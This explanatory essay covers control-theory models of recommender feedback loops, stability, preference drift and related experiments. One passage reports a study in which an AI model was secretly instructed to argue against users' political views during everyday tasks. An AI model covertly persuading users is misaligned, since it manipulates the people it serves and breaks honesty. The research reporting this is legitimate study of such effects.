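# Closed-loop stability analysis and preference drift in recommender systems

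## The loop between a user and a recommender, and what stability means

A recommender system is software that chooses which few of a very large number of posts, videos, articles or products a person will see. Most large ones learn from behaviour, favouring items similar to those that the person, or people with similar histories, clicked on, watched or bought before. If what people see also changes what they like, the software is learning from preferences it helped to form. Preference drift is the resulting change, measured against what the same person would have preferred under a different feed. Control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that deals with feedback, has methods for working out whether this feedback loop settles, where it settles and how fast.

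### One trip round the loop

When someone opens an app, the recommender scores each candidate item by estimating how likely that person is to click on it, buy it or keep watching. In the standard design, as De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca describe in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), one neural network represents the user as a list of numbers, a second does the same for each item, and the score measures how well the two lists match. The highest-scoring items go to the top of the feed. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the code that X (formerly Twitter) released on 20 January 2026 also ranks posts by predicted probabilities of engagement.

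The person then sees a few items and reacts to some of them. The reactions become training data, sometimes very quickly. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes this process in a recommender built by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. One queue logged what users did, another logged the data behind each recommendation, and a program matched the two and passed the pairs to the training machines. Every few minutes, those machines sent updated parameters to the servers choosing content, but only for users and items with new data. Some reactions took longer to arrive, since a shopper may buy a product days after first seeing it.

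ByteDance's engineers wanted this speed because users' interests change, a problem that machine-learning researchers call concept drift. Liu and colleagues treated the change as external, something the model had to keep up with. To a control theorist, the recommender itself may cause some of it.

The loop can also close without any change in the user. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, distinguish an "individual" loop, in which recommendations change what someone wants, from a "feature" loop, in which they change only the platform's record of that person. For example, recorded watch time depends on what the platform showed. A feature loop can also make the recommender more accurate. In one of their simulations, the recommender initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the error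 had almost disappeared after 50,000 steps of feedback. A change in a recommender's output over time is therefore weak evidence that its users' preferences have changed.

### Plant, controller, state and output

In a house with a thermostat, the house is the *plant*, the system that a controller acts on. The thermostat is the *controller*, which sets the input to the plant, in this case heat. The *state* consists of the quantities that, together with future inputs, determine how the system will evolve, roughly the temperatures of the air and walls. The *output* is what the controller can measure, which here is the reading on its sensor. A boiler on a timer runs in *open loop*, because the indoor temperature doesn't affect when it fires. With a thermostat, the system is a *closed loop*, because each new input depends on how the house responded to earlier ones.

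In a recommender system the user is the plant and the recommender is the controller. Write x(t) for the user's preference or opinion at step t, u(t) for the recommended content and y(t) for the reaction, such as a click. De Pasquale and colleagues put the user into two equations:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) and y(t) = g(x(t), u(t)).

The first describes how content changes the person, and the second describes how the person reacts to it. Particular models define f using a few more quantities. The anchor x0 is the opinion towards which the user is pulled when outside influence stops, and α is its weight. β is the weight of the user's present opinion, or memory, and the susceptibility γ is the weight of newly seen content. The exploration rate ε belongs to the recommender and is the probability that it shows the option it currently rates lower.

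The thermostat analogy fails in two ways. First, a thermostat has a target for the temperature, such as 20 degrees, whereas a recommender built to raise engagement has a goal for clicks, y, but none for the user's preference, x, so the preference ends up at whatever value results from pursuing clicks. Second, a thermometer measures temperature almost directly, while a click depends on both the person and what was offered.

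Control theorists came to the subject from opinion dynamics, which models how people's views change as they hear from one another. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (2024) starts from the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people average their neighbours' opinions with their own initial one, and adds the recommender as an artificial user whose "opinion" is the position of the recommended item. Nothing in the network updates that opinion, so it acts as a control input to a standard linear system. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) had already modelled a single reader and a news aggregator that learns from clicks.

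De Pasquale and colleagues argue that designing a recommender is a control problem, because recommendations affect users and users' reactions affect later recommendations. Designers have mostly not treated it as one. The Netflix Prize of 2006–2010 turned the field towards accurately predicting held-out ratings, but a fixed set of past ratings does not record how users react to new recommendations. A one-time correction can also fail, because the loop continues and may recreate the imbalance that the correction removed.

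The same authors concede that validated models of users are scarce and that long-run and counterfactual data are hard to get. An engineer can heat a room, measure how its temperature changes, and fit the equation to the measurements. Until someone does the equivalent for users, control theory is better supported as a way to pose questions than as a source of numerical estimates.

### Two groups and a threshold

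The simplest worked example comes from De Pasquale and colleagues, who took the scenario from Pagan and colleagues. A platform recommends one kind of content, say political news. A user's opinion x lies between 0 (strong disinterest) and 1 (strong interest), and the recommender follows a threshold:

u(t) = 1 if x(t) is above 0.5, and u(t) = 0 otherwise.

At each step the user moves a fraction a of the way towards the content:

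x(t+1) = (1 − a)x(t) + a·u(t).

Here a is the susceptibility γ in a model that has no anchor, so that α = 0 and β = 1 − a.

Take a = 0.1 and two users who start at 0.55 and 0.45 (an illustration). The first sees content at 1 and moves to 0.595, then to about 0.64, and after ten steps to about 0.84. The second sees content at 0 and moves to 0.405, then to about 0.36, and after ten steps to about 0.16. A gap of 0.1 has become a gap of 0.69. For a user above the threshold the remaining distance to 1 shrinks by the same factor at every step:

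1 − x(t) = (1 − a)^t · (1 − x(0)).

The paper uses two groups, one spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. At a = 0.1, the difference between their averages would grow from 0.2 to about 0.72 in ten steps, and eventually to 1.

An *equilibrium* is a value of the state at which the loop stays once it gets there. This loop has two, x = 1 and x = 0. Every start above 0.5 leads to 1, and every other start leads to 0. These two ranges are the *basins of attraction* of the two equilibria. The border between them, 0.5, is not an equilibrium, because a user at exactly 0.5 sees content at 0 and moves down to 0.45.

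The example assumes that the recommender has exact access to x and does not have to estimate it. The threshold rule is also a guess at how engagement-driven platforms behave. It does not follow from the measure of engagement that the paper later uses, the product x·u. On a scale from 0 to 1, that product is zero whenever u = 0, so a recommender that maximised it would show content at 1 to everybody. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that people also engage with posts that offend or enrage them, which the rule leaves out.

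They then try a remedy in which the recommender, with some probability, ignores the threshold and draws its content at random from the whole range. As an illustration, if that happens one time in five, the average content for a user above 0.5 is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so the user hovers around 0.9 instead of approaching 1. The groups become less extreme, but most of the gap between them remains. In the paper's simulations, which followed 100 users for 30 steps, more randomness reduced both polarisation and engagement.

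### Three things "stable" can mean

In the weakest sense, a system is stable if its state stays within bounds. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a standard control textbook, explains stability in similar terms, as bounded disturbances giving bounded errors. A thermostat that switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 keeps the temperature bounded but never lets it settle. FBSwiki's *Dynamic Behavior* calls such an endlessly repeating path a limit cycle. For the two users above, each new opinion is a weighted average of numbers between 0 and 1, so it stays in that range whatever the recommender does. Proving that it is bounded would therefore reveal nothing about the recommender.

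A stronger claim is that the state returns to an equilibrium after a small push. From here on, *stable equilibrium* means an equilibrium with this property, technically called asymptotic stability. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, split it into two conditions: a state that starts close enough to the equilibrium must stay close and eventually converge to it. They give an example that meets only the second condition, in which a tiny push can send the state all the way round a circle before it comes back. Such a detour could matter more to a person than the fact that the state eventually returns.

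Both equilibria of the threshold example pass this test. Near either one, a small displacement shrinks to 0.9 of its size on each trip round the loop. This multiplier is the *loop gain*, and in a linear system with a single state variable, a gain between −1 and 1 guarantees that the state returns to equilibrium. In the threshold example, the displacement must be small enough for the user to return. If an outside event moves a user from 1 to 0.6, the user climbs back to 1, but a user moved from 1 to 0.45 goes to 0.

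The strongest stability claim is that the loop reaches the same place from every starting point, which Dahleh and colleagues call global asymptotic stability. A working thermostat comes close to this in winter, since the house ends up near 20 degrees whether it began the day at 5 or 15. The threshold example does not meet this standard, because where a user ends up depends on which side of 0.5 they began.

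A loop that pushes people apart can still be stable. Such a loop has positive feedback, which means it amplifies changes. Pagan and colleagues explain that positive feedback, often equated with instability, is guaranteed to produce it only in linear systems. Here the content must stay between 0 and 1, so the push fades as the user approaches either limit.

A stable outcome is not necessarily desirable. In another of their simulations, users who received no recommendation left the platform, and the newcomers who replaced them tended to belong to whichever group was already larger. The less interested group fell from 504 of 1,000 users to 89 over 10,000 steps and stayed at about that level, which is also a stable equilibrium.

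### Drift from what?

Both users in the threshold example end at a stable equilibrium, and both users' preferences have drifted. Measuring that drift requires stating a baseline, which is the feed the user would otherwise have had. Preference drift is the user's preference under the recommender minus what that user's preference would have been at the same time under the baseline.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the answer. The illustrative table below compares the two users after ten steps at a = 0.1 with three baselines. The first is no platform, with nothing else acting on the user. The second is a random feed, half of it at 1 and half at 0. The third is a chronological feed from followed accounts, 80% of whose posts are at 1. The baseline figures for the two feeds are averages.

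| Baseline | User from 0.55: baseline value | Drift | User from 0.45: baseline value | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No platform | 0.55 | +0.29 | 0.45 | −0.29 |
| Random feed | 0.52 | +0.33 | 0.48 | −0.33 |
| Chronological feed | 0.71 | +0.13 | 0.68 | −0.52 |

The recommender and the users are the same in every row. Relative to the chronological feed, the second user has drifted four times as far as the first.

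A plain before-and-after comparison also has a baseline, because it assumes that the person would not otherwise have changed. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) called this baseline very crude in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. People change their minds anyway, and a recommender built to minimise departures from initial preferences would try to prevent that. Ideally, they would compare with a user who could see and weigh all available content. Since no such user exists, they used a random recommender instead and called the resulting changes "natural preference shifts".

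In their simulation, the engagement-driven recommenders pushed users towards one end of the preference space, while users with the random feed moved towards the other. A before-and-after comparison would have missed the part of the difference that came from the random-feed users' movement. But a random feed is not neutral either, since it reflects whatever the platform has in stock.

Control theorists tend to use the system without its input as their baseline. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, design a recommender that is penalised for moving opinions far from an "uncontrolled baseline". A follow-up, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), penalises distance from the uncontrolled equilibrium, the point at which opinions would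 settle without the recommender. Setting the input to zero is easy in an equation, but on a real platform or in an experiment on a live feed, someone has to decide what people see instead.

### Direction, size, speed and reversibility

A useful prediction about drift would specify which way preferences move, how far, how fast, and whether they go back. Calling the loop stable does not, by itself, specify any of these.

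In the threshold example, preferences move away from 0.5. Measured against a no-platform baseline, the size of the shift is the distance from the starting point to the nearer extreme, which is 0.45 for both users.

Speed is harder to judge because the model measures time in steps of no fixed length. De Pasquale and colleagues note that platforms choose content within seconds or minutes, while opinions shift over weeks or months. If a step were a single post, then with a = 0.1, ten posts would move someone from 0.55 to 0.84, which is hard to believe. As an illustration, spreading the same movement over a thousand posts would require an a of about 0.001.

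To reverse the change while the recommender is still running, the user must be shown enough items at 0 to fall below the threshold. In this illustration, that takes one item when the user is at 0.55, five in a row after ten steps, when the user is at 0.84, and seven in a row at 1. Even then the user does not return to 0.55, because the same recommender now pulls towards 0. If the recommender is instead switched off after the ten steps, the user in this model stays at 0.84 indefinitely. With an anchor, the same user would move back towards x0. The equations cannot show whether real people have such an anchor or how strongly it pulls.

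## How recommended content changes a user's preferences

The simplest way to study how a user responds to content is to hold the feed fixed, so that clicks don't affect it. If preferences still change, the cause is the user's response to the content. Researchers have proposed several rules for that response, and these differ, sometimes even in the direction of the change they predict. Experiments have tested only some of them.

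### A user with an anchor

Rossi and colleagues gave their news reader the rule

x(t+1) = αx0 + βx(t) + γu(t),

in which no weight is negative and the three add up to 1. Opinions run from −1 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly in favour), and each article sits at one end or the other. The next opinion is a weighted average of the initial opinion, the present one and the article. Every headline counts, whether or not the reader clicks on it. Rossi and colleagues chose this assumption deliberately: if the reader absorbs all content in the same way, any bias in the resulting opinion must come from what the aggregator showed.

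Suppose the content never changes. The equilibrium x\* then satisfies x\* = αx0 + βx\* + γu. Since 1 − β = α + γ, this gives

x\* = (αx0 + γu)/(α + γ).

Subtracting the equilibrium from both sides of the rule leaves x(t+1) − x\* = β(x(t) − x\*). The distance to the equilibrium therefore shrinks by the factor β at every step, and

x(t) = x\* + β^t · (x(0) − x\*).

The user's preference settles between the anchor and the content, at a fraction γ/(α + γ) of the distance from the anchor. This final position depends only on the ratio of γ to α, while the speed depends on their sum. For example, with the anchor at x0 = 0, content at u = 1 and α = γ = 0.1, a preference that starts at the anchor settles at 0.5 and covers half of that distance in about three steps. With α = γ = 0.001, it also settles at 0.5 but takes about 350 steps to get halfway there. A user who barely responds to a single item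 can therefore still drift far in the long run if the pull of the anchor is equally weak.

For any fixed feed and any β below 1, the equilibrium is the same from every starting point. The threshold example had two equilibria because the recommender showed different content to different people.

When the content stops, the remaining weights, α and β, no longer add up to 1, so the model needs another assumption. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, divide both by α + β. The distance to x0 is then multiplied by β/(α + β) at each step, so the drift always fades more slowly than it built up. In the faster illustration above, half the drift disappears in about six steps, compared with three for half of it to build up. Setting u = 0 instead would be a mistake, because 0 stands for balanced content on this scale. With α = γ,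 a user whose anchor is 0.6 would settle at 0.3 if shown only balanced articles, but would return to 0.6 if shown no articles.

### Content that repels

Under the linear rule all content attracts, and the most distant content attracts most. Under *biased assimilation*, people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, studied a version that Hązła and colleagues had proposed in 2019 to explain polarisation. The preference x is now a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow of length 1, and so is each item u. The user's liking for an item is x·u, the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. After each item, the preference becomes

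x(t) + γ(x(t)·u(t))u(t), rescaled to length 1.

The rule turns the user's preference vector towards an item the user likes and away from one the user dislikes. It has no anchor, and γ is a step size rather than a weight in an average.

Dean and Morgenstern prove that if a platform always shows a user the same item, the user's preference converges to that item if they start with some liking for it, and to its exact opposite if they start with some dislike. Their formula implies that the tangent of the angle between the preference and its limit is multiplied by 1/(1 + γ) at every step. With γ = 0.1, a user who starts 80 degrees from the item is 65 degrees away after ten showings and less than 3 degrees away after fifty. A user who starts at 100 degrees is at 177 after fifty, so the two users start 20 degrees apart and end almost opposed despite seeing the same content. Under the linear rule,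 a shared feed would instead bring users closer together, halving the gap between two users with α = γ.

According to Dean and Morgenstern, Hązła and colleagues showed that a population seeing the same randomly chosen items will almost surely split into two opposed camps. So if biased assimilation is right, a population can polarise without personalisation.

### Steering a preference, or holding it still

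In this model, a platform whose only goal is for users to like what they see needs only to find one item that each user likes slightly and keep showing it. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total shortfall from perfect ratings stays below a fixed limit, however long the platform continues. The choice of item affects that limit but not the eventual rating, so high ratings would be poor evidence that the platform had found what the person originally wanted. If the platform shows each user the available item closest to their preferences, preferences also cluster around those items, a loss of variety that Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse".

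Keeping a user's preference where it started is harder. Repeatedly showing the item nearest to the initial preference fails unless the two match exactly, because the user's preference drifts towards the item and stays there. The cumulative deviation from the initial preference then grows in proportion to time.

A random mix of items can do better. Let the platform show item u₁ with probability w₁, item u₂ with probability w₂ and so on. On average, each update multiplies the preference by I + γM, where I is the identity matrix and

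M = w₁u₁u₁ᵀ + w₂u₂u₂ᵀ + …

Repeatedly multiplying a vector by a matrix of this kind turns the vector towards the matrix's dominant eigenvector, the direction the matrix stretches most. The platform can therefore choose probabilities that make the user's own preference the dominant eigenvector.

Whether a platform can hold a user's preference steady depends on which items it has. If it shows two items equally often, one 30 degrees to each side of the preference, M multiplies the preference's component along the middle direction by 0.75 and the perpendicular component by 0.25. The preference therefore stays in the middle, even though the platform has no item there. With the items 50 degrees to each side, the factors become 0.41 and 0.59. The middle is then an unstable equilibrium, and a slight imbalance sends the preference off to one side.

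The theorem requires that the user become less sensitive over time, with the step size falling roughly as 1/t, that the user start within 45 degrees of the target, and that the largest eigenvalue exceed the next one by enough. Under these conditions, with high probability, the remaining misalignment shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. If the target is the initial preference and the items in the mix don't point against one another, the accumulated departure grows only logarithmically. With a constant step size, the preference never settles because each new item moves it, but it can stay near the target if γ is small.

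The platform must also know the user's initial preference, which it would have to infer from the user's reactions. The method also works for other targets that meet the conditions, so a platform that can keep preferences from changing could use the same calculation to change them.

### Three rules from psychology

Neither of these rules was originally based on observations of how people respond to films or posts. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) argued in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* that modellers should start from effects psychologists have documented, and wrote equations for three of them.

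*Mere exposure* is the tendency to like things more after seeing them often:

x(t+1) = x(t) + γ(u(t) − x(t)).

In one cited experiment, people rated the shape of made-up products. Each additional viewing raised the ratings by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

*Hedonic adaptation* is the return to a baseline after a pleasure or a disappointment wears off:

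x(t+1) = x(t) + α(x0 − x(t)).

This equation has no term for the content. The studies behind it cover only short periods. In one, listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute into the song.

If both effects act at once, the total change is γ(u − x) + α(x0 − x), which is the anchored linear rule in another form. The reader in Rossi and colleagues' model can therefore be described as someone who comes to like familiar content while drifting back to a baseline.

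*Operant conditioning* is the tendency to repeat what was rewarding. Curmei and colleagues take the user's rating of the present item and subtract an average of earlier ratings in which recent ones can count for more. The arctangent of the difference is the surprise, s. After a pleasant surprise the preference moves towards the item, and after an unpleasant one towards its opposite:

x(t+1) = x(t) + γ|s|(±u(t) − x(t)).

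The table below shows an example that uses all the rules. A user rates an item at −0.2, has a baseline rating of −0.5 for it, and sees it at every step. Both α and γ are 0.1.

| Rule | Rating after one showing | Where the rating goes if the feed never changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | −0.08 | 1 |
| Hedonic adaptation | −0.23 | −0.5 |
| Anchored linear rule | −0.11 | 0.25 |
| Biased assimilation | −0.22 | −1 |
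| Operant conditioning, earlier content rated 0.3 | −0.24 | No fixed limit |
| Operant conditioning, earlier content rated −0.6 | −0.15 | No fixed limit |

The same person with the same feed comes to love the item, loathe it, or return to an earlier mild dislike, depending on the rule that governs how preferences change. Under operant conditioning, even whether the person's liking for the item first rises or falls depends on what they saw before.

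The last two rows have no limits because preferences in the simulations by Curmei and colleagues swung back and forth under a constant feed. A pleasant surprise strengthens the preference, which raises the next rating and produces another pleasant surprise, until expectations catch up. A random disappointment then moves the preference towards the item's opposite. This direction is almost directly backwards, so even a small disappointment weakens the preference considerably. Ratings then fall faster than expectations, each showing disappoints more than the last, and the user loses interest until expectations are low enough for the cycle to restart.

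Curmei and colleagues prove that any mixture of their three rules keeps preferences bounded, which is only the weakest form of stability. They know of no psychological evidence for the swings in preference, and they did not fit the rules to data from a recommender. Their equations show how each effect would change content preferences if it worked as the rules assume.

### What laboratory experiments have measured

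Experimenters have tested update rules mainly on the related question of how people revise an opinion or estimate after seeing someone else's. These experiments give the anchored rule some support. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), by Anton Proskurnikov and Roberto Tempo, cites experimental validation of the rule's group version, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in small and medium-sized groups.

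The repulsion in biased assimilation has less experimental support. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, asked 89 students for their opinions on 31 issues, on a scale from 0 to 100, and then showed them one other person's opinion at a time. On average, students moved towards the other person's opinion, not away from it, and they moved further when it was more distant. For illustration, their fitted equation implies that a student who was 50 points away moved about 10 points closer.

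In a second experiment, with 100 students, the researchers also tried to make participants dislike each other, for instance by revealing that a partner had defected in a prisoner's dilemma game. Students moved away from their partner's opinion 8.7% of the time with this manipulation and 7.4% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The manipulation lowered ratings of the partner only modestly, so stronger hostility might still push opinions apart. The students were also responding to a number from a stranger, whereas someone who dislikes a genre of music hears the song itself.

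People vary a good deal in how far they move. Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, recruited 861 people online to estimate the share of a colour in a picture or the number of items in it. Participants answered, saw other people's answers and revised their own, twice. The researchers fitted the rule

x(t+1) = x(t) + γ(average answer − x(t))

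with a separate γ for each person and each round. Most values lay between 0 and 0.5, so people typically gave their own answer more weight than the group's. A few were negative, which the researchers put down to participants who already agreed with the group and had nowhere to move but away. Neither personality, education nor gender significantly predicted a person's γ.

Unlike earlier studies, Vande Kerckhove and colleagues tested the rule on answers they had not used to fit it. Giving everybody the same typical pair of γ values, one for each revision, reduced the prediction error by 31% in the colour task and 18% in the counting task, compared with assuming that nobody changed their answer. Each game consisted of one picture, a first answer and two revisions. Fitting γ to each person separately gave worse predictions than assuming no change until the researchers had data from more than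 five games per person. A possible reason is that people's own revisions were unpredictable. In a control experiment, this unpredictability accounted for more than two-thirds of the rule's remaining error, which no model could remove.

Averaging may not be the right rule even for these data. Mei, Bullo and colleagues (2019) reanalysed them in *Rethinking the Micro-Foundation of Opinion Dynamics* and found that the median of the group's answers predicted people's next answers with about half the typical error of the mean. This comparison somewhat favours the median, because the mean rule assumes that people move all the way to the group's average, and Vande Kerckhove and colleagues had already found that most people don't. The median still did better when Mei and colleagues added weights for people's present or initial answers. If people follow a median, an extreme item influences them no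 more than a moderate one on the same side, whereas under the linear rule the extreme item influences them most.

Mei and colleagues also report that the added weights changed over time and were not a lasting trait of the person. Those weights correspond to β and α, which the equations treat as constants. Takács and colleagues similarly found that a second round of influence moved people far less than the first.

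Many exposures leave a person's opinion unchanged, including 58% of first exposures in the second experiment by Takács and colleagues. In *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention*, Thompson, Tian and colleagues (2026) modelled this with a rule in which a person responds to an item with some probability and otherwise ignores it. They compared versions of the rule on 15 datasets, including those from both of these research groups, and allowing for ignored content improved predictions on 13. In one experiment that labelled its sources as reliable 20%, 50% or 80% of the time, the estimated probability of a response was 0.45 for the least reliable source and 0.81 for the most reliable.

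A measured γ combines how often people respond with how far they move when they do. For example, someone who moves a tenth of the way toward the recommended content every time has the same average response as someone who moves halfway one time in five. Under the linear rule, their opinions also have the same long-run average, but the second person's opinion fluctuates much more.

Like Takács and colleagues, Thompson and colleagues found no sign that people move away from opinions merely because those opinions are far from their own. They had less success with data from the Russian social network VKontakte than in the laboratory, as no influence rule predicted changes in VKontakte users' political positions noticeably better than a random walk.

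None of these experiments shows how far a feed moves a preference. When people guess how many dots are in a picture, other people's guesses are useful evidence, and it is sensible to move towards them. The value of γ from such a task may therefore not carry over to taste in videos. The experiments also lasted only minutes, so they don't measure how preferences change over months.

### Small inputs over weeks

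In a longer experiment, reported in *Digital Addiction*, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song paid people to use social media less for a limited period. The participants kept using it less after the payments ended. This fits habit formation, in which past use raises the desire for present use. But the habit is a preference for spending time on the apps, and it could change without any change in what people want to see there.

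The closest evidence on sustained attempts to shift an opinion comes from a chatbot study. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a custom assistant for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some got a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others kept the ordinary assistant, and some of these users had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

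Eight weeks of hidden persuasion in August and September 2026 moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

This is partly because the hidden arguments seldom reached anyone. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants assigned to it never saw a mention. But Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who did receive an argument, the effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words naming the policy per conversation, compared with 212 when the arguments were open. Participants whose earlier conversations offered more openings received over twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

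The anchored rule predicts that repeated small pushes in such a campaign should add up at first and then level off, once the pull of the anchor cancels each new push. How soon this happens depends on how quickly an effect fades, and a side experiment gives a rough estimate. Participants paid to discuss social media with a favourably biased assistant shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the difference was 0.101. If the fading is exponential, half the effect disappears in about four weeks. Equal weekly pushes would then reach about three-quarters of their ceiling after eight weeks, though this is only a loose illustration because both estimates have wide margins of error.

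The weekly surveys showed no clear growth, but their margins of error were too wide to detect a gradual rise to 0.034. The pushes were also unequal, because many participants encountered their first argument only in the last three weeks. The results make a large build-up over eight weeks unlikely in this setting, but they cannot distinguish a small build-up from none.

A chatbot also differs from a recommender, so experiments on feeds are better evidence about feeds. A chatbot's user chooses the topic, whereas a feed chooses nearly everything on the screen. The assistant pushed against each person's existing view in a direction fixed in advance, so the persuasion was close to open loop. A recommender trained on clicks instead tends to show people what they already respond to.

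### Is there a stored preference to change?

Every rule so far assumes that the user already has a preference x and that content changes it. Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that in their models people have preferences even about items they have never seen. Some psychologists think instead that people construct at least some of their preferences at the moment of choice, from what comes to mind and the options available.

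Inconsistent answers are the weakest evidence for this. Vande Kerckhove and colleagues cite an experiment in which Vul and Pashler asked people the same question twice, some time apart, and got different answers. But a stored preference with random noise would also produce this result, and a researcher could recover that preference by averaging many answers.

The effect of the menu is harder to remove by averaging. Mei and colleagues point to research on extremeness aversion, the tendency to choose the middle option of an ordered set. Suppose a viewer is offered a mild political video and a strident one, and picks the mild one. If the recommender adds a third video that is even more strident, the second becomes the middle option and may get the click. The viewer's taste would appear to have changed, but the choice would revert once the third video was removed. In the equations from control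 theory, this effect belongs in g, which describes how a person reacts, not in f, which describes how the person changes. To measure preference drift, a researcher would therefore have to offer the same menu to people who had seen different feeds.

The side experiment by Velez and colleagues comes close to such a test. Both groups answered the same questions three weeks after the conversations, and their answers still differed, so the conversations still had some effect. People's attitudes may have changed, or they may have remembered a few arguments and used them to put together an answer when asked.

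Control theory can accommodate either account, because a state is the information needed to predict what happens next. A model of operant conditioning already needs more than x, since the next change in x also depends on what the user has come to expect. If people assemble preferences from memories, the memories are the state and x only summarizes them. An equation in x alone might then fit well while the available options and the setting stay the same, but fail when either changes.

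## What clicks reveal about preferences

The rules above describe how x changes, but a platform cannot observe x. It has records of clicks, likes and watch time, and must infer from them what the person wants. Sattar, Jedra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity*, give the simplest equation linking the two:

y(t) = u(t)·x(t) + noise,

where x describes the user's tastes, u the item and y the reaction, such as a star rating. The reaction is a product, so it can change while the user stays the same. On the scale from −1 to 1, someone at x = 0.4 reacts at 0.2 to an article at 0.5 and at 0.4 to an article at 1. If the article stayed at 0.5 and the person moved to x = 0.8, the platform would record the same increase.

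### Why clicks change

Suppose a viewer clicked on half the cooking videos in their feed last month and a fifth this month. Their taste may have changed, or the recommender may have switched to different cooking videos or moved them down the page, where fewer people look. De Pasquale and colleagues list this last effect, position bias, among the distortions in recommenders' training data, along with conformity bias, in which people's reactions follow what others seem to think.

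A viewer who stops clicking on cooking videos may just have had enough cooking for today. Mood matters too. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) lists it with audio and production style among the things that make a video suit someone. A redesign can also change behaviour suddenly. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2021 internal Meta document about hiding the number of likes on posts. Only 0.72% of people hid the number when they had to opt in, but 35% left it hidden when that was the default.

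In the equations, a different feed changes u and a redesign changes g. Satiation and mood are short-lived states separate from x. An analyst whose model contains only x will count the effects of all of these as changed taste or noise. Timing helps tell some of them apart. If a user's clicks on cooking videos drop but recover after a night's sleep, satiation probably caused the drop. If all users' clicks drop on the day of a redesign, the redesign is a more likely cause than a sudden change in everyone's taste.

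Some logs don't record what people saw. *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, an October 2026 audit of a personalised news service, used 95,143 logged recommendations. Each record meant that the system had put an article on a ranked list, but not that the article had reached the reader's screen. The logs also didn't record the order of events within a day, so a reader might have clicked on an article before the system recommended it.

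### Two readers with the same clicks

Even a complete log can leave the dynamics undetermined. For example, two readers, Ana and Ben, both follow the anchored linear rule with β = 0.8, start at x = 0.2, and click on an article with probability (1 + x·u)/2.

Ana's anchor is 0.2, with α = γ = 0.1, so the articles influence her. Ben's anchor is 0.6, with α = 0.2 and γ = 0, so the articles have no effect on him. He is returning to his usual opinion after something else lowered it. On each of ten visits, the recommender shows both of them an article in favour of a policy (u = 1). It then switches to articles against the policy (u = −1).

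| Visit | Article | Ana's chance of clicking | Ben's chance of clicking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | For | 72% | 72% |
| 10 | For | 77% | 77% |
| 11 | Against | 22% | 22% |
| 12 | Against | 32% | 22% |
| 16 | Against | 54% | 21% |
| 21 | Against | 65% | 20% |

While the feed contains only articles in favour, both readers' opinions follow x(t+1) = 0.12 + 0.8x(t). Their clicks depend on β and on the sum αx0 + γ, so the platform has two numbers from which to find three unknowns, α, γ and x0, and more visits of the same kind would not help. Yet by the eleventh visit the feed has moved Ana's opinion by 0.36 from what it would have been without the platform, and has not moved Ben's.

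A model is *identifiable* if the available data determine its parameters. The articles against the policy provide the missing equation because they make the clicks also depend on αx0 − γ. The first such article is not enough, since both readers have the same opinion when they see it and only Ana's changes afterward. In practice the platform would need many more, because each visit yields only a click or no click. Over visits 12 to 21, Ana would click about 5.3 times on average and Ben about 2.1 times, so by chance either reader could still have a click count typical of the other.

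Control engineers call inputs *persistently exciting* if they vary enough to identify a system. A recommender that always shows its top-rated option tends to produce a narrow feed like that of the first ten visits, which removes the variation needed to find out whether the recommender is changing people. An exploration rate ε above zero restores some of that variation.

### Learning the dynamics from reactions

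How much variation and data would be enough? Sattar, Jedra and Dean (2024), in *Learning Linear Dynamics from Bilinear Observations*, answer this for the model

x(t+1) = βx(t) + γu(t) + w(t) and y(t) = u(t)ᵀCx(t) + z(t).

x and u are lists of numbers, β, γ and C are unknown matrices, and w and z are noise. The measurement is *bilinear*, meaning it is proportional to the item when the user's state is fixed and to the user's state when the item is fixed.

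Their method replaces the unobserved x with the content that produced it. With a single taste and no noise, each reaction becomes

y(t) = Cγ·u(t)u(t−1) + Cβγ·u(t)u(t−2) + Cβ²γ·u(t)u(t−3) + …

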